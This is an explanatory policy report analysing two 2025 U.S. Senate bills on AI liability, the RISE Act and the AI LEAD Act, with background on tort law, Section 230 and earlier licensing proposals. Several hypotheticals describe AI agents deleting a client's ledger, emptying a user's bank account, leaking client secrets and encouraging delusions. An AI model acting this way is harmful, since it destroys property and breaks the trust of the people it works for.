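# Federal AI liability bills as an alternative to licensing: the RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act

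## Liability and licensing: two ways to control a risky technology

In 2025, U.S. senators introduced two bills about who should pay when an AI system hurts someone. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they published documents on how their systems work. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective systems. Both bills rely mainly on courts and the prospect of damages to control AI, whereas earlier proposals relied on an agency that could deny licenses.

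Licensing aims to prevent harm before anyone is hurt. A developer may not build or release a system until an official has approved it, much as a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. This requires an agency with staff who can evaluate the systems and a standard to judge them by. It burdens every applicant, including the many whose products would never have hurt anyone, and officials can err by approving something dangerous or delaying something useful.

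Liability applies after harm has occurred. The person harmed sues the maker, and a court decides whether the maker must pay, so nobody has to decide in advance what a safe product looks like. This requires a claimant who can show what caused the harm, a court willing to hear the case, and a defendant with enough money. Supporters of liability mainly hope that the prospect of paying will make companies careful long before anyone sues. That incentive is weaker when a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay what a court would award. A large enough disaster would make any company judgment-proof.

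The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act present the absence of advance rules as an advantage. In their one-page summary, posted on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, they stress that the bill prescribes no particular development steps and holds companies accountable for their choices. Developers could choose their own safety measures, but a court would learn of a bad choice from someone already harmed by it.

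### The legal terms

Tort law requires a person who wrongfully harms another to pay for the harm. Most tort claims rest on negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. For example, a shopkeeper who leaves a puddle on the floor all morning is negligent toward a customer who slips in it. Under strict liability, a person is liable no matter how careful they were. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls a person, even if the cage was the best available.

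Product liability is the part of tort law that holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for defective products. There are three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a cracked neck on one soda bottle in a batch. A design defect is in the plan itself, so every unit has it, as when a space heater's base is so narrow that it tips over easily. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction, as when a drain cleaner's label doesn't say that it gives off poisonous gas when mixed with bleach. Courts usually apply strict liability to manufacturing defects. For design defects, many require the claimant to prove that the maker could have used a safer, reasonable alternative design, which involves much of the same inquiry into the maker's care as a negligence claim. Copies of an AI model are alike, so disputes about AI tend to concern design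 and warnings.

A safe harbor protects anyone who meets stated conditions from liability. A town might provide that a homeowner who salts the sidewalk by eight in the morning is not liable if a neighbor falls on it at nine. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. If Congress fixed the wording of every bicycle-helmet label and barred the states from adding to it, no state could require a longer one. Preemption matters here because most American tort law is state law. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) combines the two devices, since a developer that qualified for the safe harbor would also be immune from the matching claims under state law. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could still provide stronger protections.

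### Whether software is a product

Product liability applies to products, and in 2025 it was unclear whether software was one. Courts had traditionally expected a product to be tangible and had often treated software as a service, as the law firm Weil noted in *Litigation Trends 2025* (2025). A claimant suing over a service must generally prove negligence and cannot rely on the tests for defects.

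The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute writes and judges often follow, excludes services from its definition of products even when a business sells them. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points to a note in the Restatement, however, that says numerous commentators wanted courts to treat software as a product. AI is even harder to classify. *AI as a Product* notes that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after it takes in new data, so there may be no fixed design to examine. Several companies may also have helped create or provide the system: the developer, the data suppliers, and the deployer, which operates it or offers it to others.

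In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida allowed a product liability claim to go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over the suicide of a minor who had used the company's chatbot. The court treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. At this early stage, the court decided only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim, and its ruling binds no other court.

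Whether AI systems are legally products was still disputed in late 2026. In October, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, maintaining that ChatGPT cannot be a product at all (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their suits, and OpenAI asked for dismissal again in late November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Advocates of product liability have also turned to legislation. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, offered state legislatures a draft statute whose first stated purpose is to designate the most advanced models as products (Tsalidis, 2026, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*). The AI LEAD Act would settle the question for federal claims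 by defining every AI system as a "covered product".

### Section 230

An online company sued over text it displays will look first to Section 230, which Congress enacted in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A woman defamed on a social network, for example, can sue the person who wrote the post but not the network. Brannon and Holmes (2024) explained to Congress in *Section 230* that courts have applied the provision to many kinds of lawsuits and used it to displace state laws. It is therefore both an immunity and a preemption clause.

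Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helped to create. Many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this test with the housing site Roommates.com. A federal appeals court upheld the site's immunity for an open text box where users described the roommate they wanted, but not for search tools the site had built to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

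A chatbot's answer is hard to place on either side of that line. Some commentators argue that the company is the author because its model composes the text, most clearly when it "hallucinates" a claim that appears nowhere in its training data. Others reply that a chatbot produces nothing until a user prompts it and that it draws on other people's writing, so its answers resemble search engine snippets or autocomplete suggestions. Courts have found search companies immune for both. The Congressional Research Service expected immunity to vary with the product and the legal claim, and thought a system that mostly retrieves text would have a better case than one that mostly invents it.

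Legal opinion has leaned against extending Section 230 immunity to AI-generated content. At a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI-generated poetry and polemics go beyond picking or digesting content. GZERO Media reported that many legal experts regard chatbot output as the company's own speech. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) that the immunity "almost certainly" does not cover AI-generated content, and noted that Character.AI had not claimed it in the case over its chatbot. None of these views is a court ruling, and Hawley had tried to remove the doubt in 2023 with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the immunity.

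Courts have mostly decided the first chatbot cases under ordinary negligence, product liability and defamation law rather than Section 230, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). One claimant lost in May 2025, when a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against a man who complained of false statements by ChatGPT, because the company had warned users about errors and had worked to reduce them. Quinn Emanuel concluded that a claim gets further the more closely it targets a system's design and safety features, and the less it depends on the publication of someone's words. This gives claimants a second reason to want AI systems to count as products, although design claims against online services have had "mixed results" in overcoming Section 230 immunity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*.

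The law on older platforms was also changing in these years. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that a platform may be liable for what its algorithm recommends, while the Fourth Circuit ruled the other way in a case against Meta. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort* predicts that this split will last until the Supreme Court resolves it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense against liability but gives no immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon's *section 230* pages on Techdirt sharply criticize that ruling, arguing that the provision was valuable mainly because it ended weak cases early, before legal bills mounted.

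Neither 2025 bill names Section 230, and the RISE Act would leave any other federal immunity as it stands. Section 230 comes up in the debate mostly as a precedent. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes immunity for AI companies, argues that Congress protected the internet industry in its early years, found the consequences nearly impossible to correct, and is now under pressure to repeat the mistake. The analogy is loose, because Section 230 protects companies from claims over other people's content without requiring them to publish anything in return, whereas Lummis proposed conditional protection for a company's own product when licensed professionals use it.

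### The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

Before these bills, two prominent proposals had relied on an agency to regulate AI. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology and announced one of them, a framework for AI legislation, on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023).

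The one-page outline that Senator Blumenthal's office published would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, companies would need programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules because the senators feared capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. The outline also proposed a private right to sue AI companies and a clear statement that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Hawley thus supported licensing and lawsuits as parts of one plan two years before he cosponsored the AI LEAD Act.

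The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned on catastrophic risks (mass death, or damage that no company could pay for), put the same combination into a full model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The group's *Release* (2024) of 9 April announced the bill, which would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The blogger thezvi went through the text section by section in *RTFB*. The bill would sort systems into tiers, at first by the amount of computation used in their final training run. Below 10^24 arithmetic operations, a developer would face no restrictions. Above that line, it would have to test its system every month, and stop training and report if the system scored 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks.

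The developer of a "high-concern" system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and deployment. A panel of three randomly chosen officials would decide each application within 60 days. The panel could require outside audits or insurance, and a developer that lost could appeal and then go to court.

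The liability provisions were just as demanding. They imposed strict liability, let private parties sue, and allowed punitive damages (money beyond the claimant's loss, to punish or deter). They also included joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the whole sum from any one defendant. A person who trained a model after being refused a permit would face a felony charge and, on thezvi's reading, 10 to 25 years in prison. Insurance connects the bill's licensing and liability provisions, because a developer with enough cover can pay a judgment, at least up to the limit of its policy.

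Critics attacked the permits more than the liability. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs. thezvi considered this objection reflexive and agreed with most of the bill's core ideas, but he worried about official discretion. Panels would score applicants partly on reputation, with few fixed requirements, and could favor insiders or reject applicants they disliked. He also suspected that the liability terms went too far.

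Neil Chilson objected in *Reason* that the bill would catch harmless systems such as weather models. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, answered that it exempted them. According to thezvi, their makers would still have to file a form less than two pages long, so both men were partly right. The draft had no sponsors in Congress when it came out, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a narrower successor that also included both permits and liability. Congress has enacted none of these proposals.

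### Where the two bills stand

Senator Lummis introduced the RISE Act as S. 2081 on 12 June 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Her office said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the bill did not create "blanket immunity". It attracted no cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics page *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, and its effective date, 1 December 2025, passed without a vote. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act as S. 2937 on 29 September 2025. In June 2026, the bill tracker PolicySoup still listed it in the Judiciary Committee in *AI LEAD Act*.

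A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. Its sponsor can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts from the beginning, even if a committee or one chamber had already approved it. The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act were both introduced in the 119th Congress, which ends at noon on 3 January 2027.

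## The RISE Act: immunity in exchange for published model specifications

Only the fourth of the six short sections in Senator Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would change anyone's liability. It offers an AI developer immunity from civil liability for its product's errors when a licensed professional uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification and warn professionals about the product's known weaknesses. Developers would be free to refuse, and those that kept their documents private would face the same lawsuits as before.

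### Who could claim the immunity

The RISE Act defines "developer" broadly, to include any company that trains or modifies an AI product, controls its design or intended uses, or sells it under its own name. A medical software company that puts its brand on a tool built from another firm's general-purpose model would be a developer, and so would the firm that made the model. A hospital that only installed the tool would not be a developer, but one that fine-tuned it would be, and could also claim the immunity.

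This creates a practical problem for companies that build on other firms' models, because the specification includes guidance used in training that they may never have seen. According to VentureBeat (2025), before a system went live, engineers would need to confirm that every upstream vendor had published its documents. The bill has no rule on whether one company can rely on another's publication, and its wording suggests that each developer must release the full set of documents itself.

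A learned professional must meet four tests: specialized training, a license or certificate from a federal or state authority, a duty of care to clients under professional standards, and independent judgment in the use of tools, including AI. Lummis's office gave physicians, attorneys, engineers and financial advisors as examples, though the license test excludes the many American engineers who work in industry without one. The immunity would not apply when someone asks a chatbot for medical or legal advice at home, because no professional is involved. The bill would also not affect self-driving cars, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025).

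The test of independent judgment could hurt developers. If a lawyer pastes a chatbot's brief into a court filing without reading it and her client sues the developer, the client could argue that she exercised no judgment, so she was not a "learned professional" as the bill defines one and the immunity never applied. If a court agreed, developers would lose their protection in the cases where the professional was most careless, the reverse of what Lummis intended. A court could avoid this by applying the test to the lawyer's usual practice rather than her conduct that day, but the wording allows either reading.

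### What the developer would have to publish

The model card must cover training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and the developer's measures against errors. The developer must describe these at least as rigorously as its "industry peers" do. That standard depends on how much competitors publish, and the bill doesn't identify the peers.

The model specification was the more unusual demand. It covers the instructions that set a product's basic behavior for all users, including the system prompt, which is the text a chatbot receives before the user's first message. It also covers any constitution, a written set of principles that a company uses in training, even where one AI system trains another. The instructions and scoring rubrics for human raters, whose grades of a model's answers the developer uses to train it, are included too. If a company had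 told its raters to prefer confident answers to hedged ones, a lawyer could learn this and be more suspicious of the chatbot's confident citations.

These requirements suit chatbots better than other kinds of AI. Developers train many tumor detectors on scans labeled by doctors, without a system prompt or constitution. The specification for such a detector would be nearly empty, so its maker could get immunity by providing little more than a model card and a list of known flaws.

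The definition is too wide for some other products. It includes "any other text or images" that the product receives and the end user can't see. The drafters presumably had hidden instructions in mind, but an AI medical assistant may also search a patient's records in the background, and read literally, the definition means the developer would have to publish the passages the assistant retrieves. No court is likely to require that, but the phrase would need fixing before the bill became law.

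A developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to the product's safety, and it must write a justification for each redaction when it makes it. Privacy and security are not permitted grounds. If a system prompt lists the phrases that should make a chatbot refuse questions about poisons, the developer would have to publish the list or give up the immunity, because the list concerns safety, even though publishing it would help people get around the refusals. VentureBeat raised a similar worry about attackers who study published prompts and failure modes. It is also unclear which instructions concern safety. Even an instruction about tone might, since a confident tone can lead a doctor to trust a wrong answer.

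The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses. This documentation need not be public. The developer has to disclose only the flaws it knows about, so one that tests its product lightly will have fewer to disclose. The model card partly remedies this, since it must describe the testing as rigorously as competitors do.

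No agency would check whether developers met these conditions. A developer would file nothing with the government and pay no fine for a poor model card. A judge would rule on the documents only after someone had sued and the developer had claimed immunity. The judge might have to decide whether the card matched those of competitors, whether each redaction hid only a permitted trade secret, and whether the warnings to professionals were clear. Such disputes often require evidence from the developer's files, so even a developer that had complied might face a long case. The immunity would probably be less effective than Section 230 at ending weak cases early.

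### What the immunity would remove and what it would leave

In professional use, the immunity would block negligence and strict liability claims. For example, a patient could lose even after proving that the developer had rejected a safer, reasonable alternative design. She could also lose after proving that ordinary testing would have revealed a flaw, if the developer had documented the flaws it knew about and had not been reckless.

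The immunity covers "civil liability" for errors whether or not the party suing is an injured client, so it might also stop a hospital from suing its supplier for breach of a promise about accuracy. The bill has no provision on whether the hospital and the supplier could agree otherwise in their contract.

A developer would remain liable for recklessness and willful misconduct. The bill doesn't define recklessness, which generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and state courts' definitions vary. A developer that never tested its software on scans from older machines may have been negligent. If its engineers had reported that the software failed on those scans, and it still sold the software to hospitals using those machines, a jury could find it reckless. State-law claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use would also survive.

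### Which mistakes count as errors

The immunity applies only to "errors". The bill defines an error as either an output that is false, misleading or incomplete "in a manner that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", or a failure at any task the product expressly or implicitly represents itself as able to do.

It is unclear how much of the first definition depends on foreseeability. If the foreseeability phrase qualifies only "incomplete", every false output is an error. If it qualifies the whole list, a false output is not an error when no reasonable developer could have foreseen the harm. The immunity would then protect a developer from liability for foreseeable harm but not for unforeseeable harm.

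In practice, this gap would be narrow. Negligence claims already tend to fail when the harm was unforeseeable, so a developer would mainly need protection from strict liability claims, some of which don't depend on foreseeability. The second definition would also cover many surprising failures. Software sold to find tumors fails at a represented task whenever it misses one, even if nobody could have predicted the miss.

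The definitions fit less well when an AI system takes actions as well as giving answers. Suppose an accountant asks an AI agent to summarize a client's invoices, and the agent writes an accurate summary but also deletes the ledger. The bill covers actions, but it is hard to call a deletion false, misleading or incomplete, and the agent did complete its task. The same problem arises if an AI legal assistant reveals one client's secrets to another, because the secrets are true. In both cases the client could argue that no "error" had occurred, so the developer had no immunity.

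### Late updates

A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. It loses its immunity only if it misses this deadline and the missing update then proximately causes harm, meaning that the link is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. A patient injured by an unrelated flaw could not defeat the immunity by pointing to an outdated model card. VentureBeat incorrectly reported that missing the deadline is enough to lose immunity.

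A claimant would often struggle to prove that link because she would have to show that a timely update would have changed what the professional did. If her doctor testified that he never read model cards or the vendor's notices, the developer could argue that an update would have made no difference.

Claimants could point to another provision of the bill, which requires a developer to "continuously" maintain its card and specification as a condition of immunity, with no test of causation. They could argue that a developer with an outdated card had failed to meet this condition. The developer would reply that the specific rule on late updates should prevail over the general one, as courts often hold when provisions conflict.

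The bill also never defines "artificial intelligence product", so it is unclear whether a major new version counts as a new product, whose documents must be public before release, or as a new version of an old product, for which the developer has 30 days. The update rule also refers to the separate documentation for professionals as if it were in the same paragraph as the card and the specification, but it is in the next one. A developer could therefore argue that it had no duty to keep that documentation current, though a court would probably treat the wrong reference as a clerical mistake.

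### Who pays for a missed tumor

Suppose a hospital buys software, built on a general-purpose AI model, that flags suspicious spots on chest scans. A radiologist reads a patient's scan, sees no flag and reports that her lungs are clear. A year later, doctors find a tumor that has become too advanced to remove. Her losses total $2 million, and a jury would hold the developer 60 percent responsible and the radiologist 40 percent.

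Without the Act, she could sue both the radiologist and the developer. To win against him, she would have to show that a competent radiologist would have seen the tumor. To win against the developer, she would have to prove negligence or, if the court treated the software as a product, a defect. If she won both claims in a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe $1.2 million and the radiologist, or more likely his insurer, would owe $800,000. In a state with joint and several liability, she could collect the full sum from either defendant, and whichever paid could usually recover part of it from the other.

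Under the Act, a developer that had met the conditions would owe nothing, and state law would determine who bore its $1.2 million share. In some states the jury could still assign 60 percent of the fault to the immune developer, and the patient would collect only $800,000. In others the radiologist could owe the whole $2 million and have no claim against the developer for its share.

Suppose that the tumor was so faint that even a careful radiologist would have missed it, and that the hospital had bought the software to catch such tumors. The radiologist was not negligent and owes nothing, and the Act would not change that because it adds nothing to the duties professionals already have. Without the Act, the patient could still sue the developer, but under it she could recover from no one unless she proved recklessness or showed that the developer had broken one of the conditions.

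Whether the developer kept its immunity would depend on the facts.

| Change in the facts | Would the immunity block the patient's claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer kept its system prompt secret without a written justification. | No | The developer never met the conditions. |
| The developer's own tests showed that the software missed most tumors near the collarbone, and the developer told nobody. | Probably not | It failed to document a known flaw, and a jury could find it reckless. |
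| The developer discovered that flaw on 1 March and had published no update when the radiologist read the scan in May. | No, if the patient proves that an update would have led to a correct reading | The 30 days ended on 31 March. |
| The developer discovered the flaw on 1 March, and the radiologist read the scan on 15 March. | Probably | The deadline had not passed. She might still win by proving that a timely update would have led the hospital to recheck old scans, or that the developer's silence was reckless. |
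| The hospital sent the software's reports to patients without a radiologist. | No | No learned professional used the product. |

Software that detects tumors is also a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration would ordinarily review it before sale. The bill would leave that review in place. Legal research tools and accounting assistants are not subject to a comparable review.

### Lummis's reasons

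Senator Lummis argued that developers face lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that this risk holds back innovation. Her office said that differing state liability standards discouraged investment in AI for professionals, and PYMNTS agreed that the law in this area was unclear. Lummis also argued for disclosure. She wrote on X that "we can't let labs write the rules in the shadows", and argued that professionals could check a tool's answers better if they knew its limits.

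Her office's announcement named no product that fear of lawsuits had kept off the market, so the claim about innovation was unsupported. The bill would also have left many differences between state laws in place. Qualifying developers would have had one federal immunity, but malpractice law, the meaning of recklessness and the division of damages would still have varied by state.

The announcement also described the bill as clarifying that professionals keep a legal duty to verify an AI system's outputs, but no operative provision imposes or defines such a duty. The closest language is in the findings, the introductory statements that explain why Congress is acting, one of which refers to professionals' existing obligation to understand their tools.

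Lummis's bill would preempt less state law than another proposal from the same month. The House had passed a budget bill, then before the Senate, that would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI for ten years. As PYMNTS explained, the RISE Act would displace state law only on liability for professional use, and only for developers that met its conditions.

The findings are broader than the rest of the bill. One concerns industry leaders' talk of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities. Another refers to systems that may affect "the future of human civilization". But findings create no rights or duties, and the immunity covers only professional services, so existing law would still apply to a disaster that involved no professional and client.

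The findings make more sense as a case for disclosure. A developer seeking immunity for a general-purpose chatbot that doctors used would have to publish the chatbot's specification, which researchers worried about far larger dangers could also read. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose nonprofit AI Futures Project advised Lummis's office on the draft, welcomed the push for transparency, with reservations. But a developer could sell a separate version to hospitals and publish only that version's documents. The bill would also give it no reason to publish anything about a model it used only internally.

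### The record in Congress

Lummis sat on the Commerce subcommittee that PYMNTS expected to handle the bill, but the bill made no visible progress. In July 2026, a tracker of U.S. Senate activity listed no hearing or other committee work on the bill. In August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still gave its status as "Introduced" and listed no companion bill in the House. An unrelated RISE Act, the bipartisan Respond, Innovate, Succeed, and Empower Act, reached the Senate calendar that month, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

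Other members of Congress took up AI liability in 2026, mostly to expand it. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft that would have exposed developers to the negligence and strict liability claims that Lummis wanted to limit. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) described it as a move toward product liability. But two days after the draft's release, the White House announced a national framework for AI legislation that included liability protections among its topics, according to Proskauer. In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

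By September 2026, Ted Cruz, chairman of the committee that held the RISE Act, was discussing a different plan with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that under the plan, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send auditors to test their products. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators were also considering limits on state AI laws and a power to block unsafe models. Neither account mentions immunity in exchange for published documents. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan had introduced a bill requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish transparency reports, and Steptoe's summary of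 it lists no immunity in return.

Lummis will not be in the Senate to reintroduce the bill. She announced in December 2025 that she would not seek reelection, saying she did not have "six more years in me", according to the Associated Press' *US senator from Wyoming won’t seek reelection in 2026 in Republican stronghold* (2025). Harriet Hageman, Wyoming's Republican member of the House, won the seat in November 2026, according to KTVQ's *Harriet Hageman wins Wyoming U.S. Senate race, AP projects*. She takes office on 3 January 2027, the day the bill lapses. She would join a Republican minority and choose her committees late, from a short list, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Republicans head to D.C., but enter facing headwinds* (2026). Hageman's own AI bill in the House, which Steptoe also lists, concerns federal employees who pressure AI companies to restrict what their systems produce.

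## The AI LEAD Act: a federal right to sue over defective AI systems

The AI LEAD Act would give people a new right to sue in federal court when an AI system harms them, whereas the RISE Act would block some lawsuits against AI developers. The text the U.S. Senate printed in September 2025 classifies every AI system as a product. It gives claimants four grounds for holding a developer liable: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

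Much of the bill's wording comes from existing law. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an article by the law firm Leake & Andersson, traces part of it to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators. Other passages closely follow two Restatements by the American Law Institute. The 1965 Restatement emphasizes strict liability, while the 1998 one generally expects a claimant challenging a design to show a reasonable alternative. The bill doesn't always make clear which approach governs.

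### What the bill covers

The bill defines an "artificial intelligence system" as software that can make or help with predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions toward some objective. The software must use machine learning, a statistical or symbolic model, or another "algorithmic or computational" method that affects actions or decisions. Nearly all software fits this definition, including chatbots and self-driving cars but also a spreadsheet that forecasts sales or a program that tells a thermostat when to heat the house. The bill's official purpose refers to "advanced" AI products, but the definition sets no minimum size, cost or ability. By comparison, the Center for AI Policy's model licensing bill placed no restrictions on systems trained with fewer than 10^24 operations.

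The bill also defines harm broadly, to include property damage, physical injury, death, financial loss, damage to reputation and mental anguish. Relatives could claim for losses resulting from a family member's injury. Product liability law has traditionally left purely financial losses to contract law and other kinds of claim, so an investor who lost his savings on a chatbot's stock tip would gain a right he would not usually have now.

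The bill also counts "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person" as harm. It is unclear whether the "highly offensive" test applies only to distorted behavior or also to the anguish and emotional distress listed before it. If it applies only to behavior, ordinary distress would be enough for a claim.

The bill's definition of design adapts product law to AI more than any other part of it. The definition covers choosing training data and training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning a system, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A model's abilities emerge from training rather than line-by-line programming, and some surprise its developers. Without the clause on unexpected behaviors, a developer could argue that a chatbot's habit of encouraging users' delusions wasn't part of its design because nobody had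 chosen it.

The clause does not make developers liable for every unexpected behavior. A claimant alleging careless design must still show that the risk was foreseeable, and a developer could reply that unexpected behavior is by definition unforeseeable. The claimant's best answer would probably be that the developer knew training sometimes produces harmful behaviors and should have tested for them, even if it may not have predicted this particular one.

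Because the definition presents unexpected behaviors as an example of the "usual result" of development, a developer could also argue that something a chatbot does in one conversation out of a million is not a usual result.

### The four grounds for liability

On each ground, the claimant must prove that her case is more likely than not true and that the developer's failing or the product's defect proximately caused the harm.

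To prove careless design, she must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that a reasonable alternative design was possible when it sold or distributed the product. The alternative must have been able to reduce a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out must have made the product not reasonably safe. In a table saw case, an engineer might testify that the maker could have added a blade guard. In a chatbot case, an expert might point to a filter, different training data, or a competitor's model that handled the same requests safely. The developer could reply that the change would have made the chatbot refuse harmless requests or answer other questions less well.

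The claimant doesn't need to show a safer alternative design if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill never defines the term, as Leake & Andersson point out, but it appears in a comment in the 1998 Restatement. The comment describes products, such as an exploding cigar, with so little value and so much danger that the maker should be liable even if no safer version exists. A court might apply the exception to an app that exists only to make fake nude pictures of real people. It would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which has many legitimate uses.

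When a claimant can't identify the flaw, a court may still infer that a defect caused the harm if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and other causes alone don't account for it. For example, if a man asked an AI agent to sort his receipts and it emptied his bank account, he wouldn't have to find the fault among the model's billions of weights, which even the developer's engineers might be unable to do.

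But the bill applies this inference to the claim for careless design, where the claimant must prove both that the system was defective and that the developer was careless. The inference would be more useful in a strict liability claim, which depends on the defect alone, but the bill does not extend it there.

A warning claim requires proof that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it given the science of the time, and carelessly failed to provide adequate instructions or warnings. An adequate warning is one that a reasonably prudent person would have given, in terms suited to the product's ordinary users. Developers don't have to warn about open and obvious risks, but the bill presumes that risks are not obvious to users under 18. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (Barnes & Thornburg, National Law Review, 2025) advises companies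 that this defense is unavailable when the user is a minor. That overstates the rule, because a developer can normally rebut a presumption with evidence, such as a school essay that a 17-year-old user had written about the risk.

Courts would judge a developer by what it knew when the product left its control. That works for a model that people download and run themselves, but a chatbot on the developer's own servers never leaves the developer's control. A court might treat each conversation as a new distribution and count everything the developer had learned by that day. Or it might use the launch date, which would make any later user complaints irrelevant. The National Law Review article raised a similar difficulty with proving that a system that keeps learning was defective when sold.

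An express warranty is a material, positive statement or promise about the product. If the product doesn't match the statement and someone is harmed as a result, the developer is liable however careful it was. The bill doesn't require the claimant to have read the statement. A model card could therefore create liability. If a card reported that a medical chatbot gave wrong doses in 1 percent of answers, and the true figure was 10 percent, a patient who received a wrong dose could try to hold the developer liable for the false figure. Under the RISE Act, publishing the same card would be one of the steps toward immunity.

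Strict liability would apply to a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to people who use it, or who misuse it in a way the developer could reasonably foresee. The developer would be liable even if it took all possible care. The claimant would not need to have bought anything from the developer, so a pedestrian could sue over a delivery robot that knocked her down. The developer would escape strict liability if someone else's unauthorized modification was the sole cause of the harm.

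The bill leaves unclear whether strict liability claims also require an alternative design, which may be its most important ambiguity for developers. The rule on alternatives covers any allegation that a product is "unreasonably dangerous", which is the language of strict liability, but it cites the paragraph on negligent design. If a court followed the citation, a claimant with no alternative to offer could sue under strict liability. The bill doesn't define a defective condition, so the court would have to find a test elsewhere. Courts that applied nearly the same words from the 1965 Restatement often asked whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. If a court instead applied the rule to both grounds, strict liability for a bad design would require much of the same proof as negligence.

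### Safety rules as a minimum

Under the bill, if a product violates an applicable safety statute or regulation, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses. For example, if a regulation required chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line and one chatbot didn't, a claimant would not have to persuade the jury that the referral was a good idea. She would still have to prove that the missing referral led to the harm.

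The court may consider a developer's compliance with a safety rule as evidence that the product was not defective, but may still find that it was. Under the RISE Act, by contrast, a developer that met all the conditions would be immune. The AI LEAD Act creates no safety rules of its own for developers, so this provision would have little effect until Congress, a federal agency or perhaps a state wrote some.

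### When a deployer has to pay

Deployers would usually avoid liability under the bill. A deployer is liable as a developer if it makes a "substantial modification" to the product, or if it intentionally misuses the product contrary to its intended use and harm results. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorized nor could reasonably have anticipated, and that alters the product's purpose or how it works. Changes that only reduce risk don't count. A clinic would not be liable for installing a chatbot to book appointments, but it probably would be if it altered the chatbot to diagnose rashes without the developer's permission.

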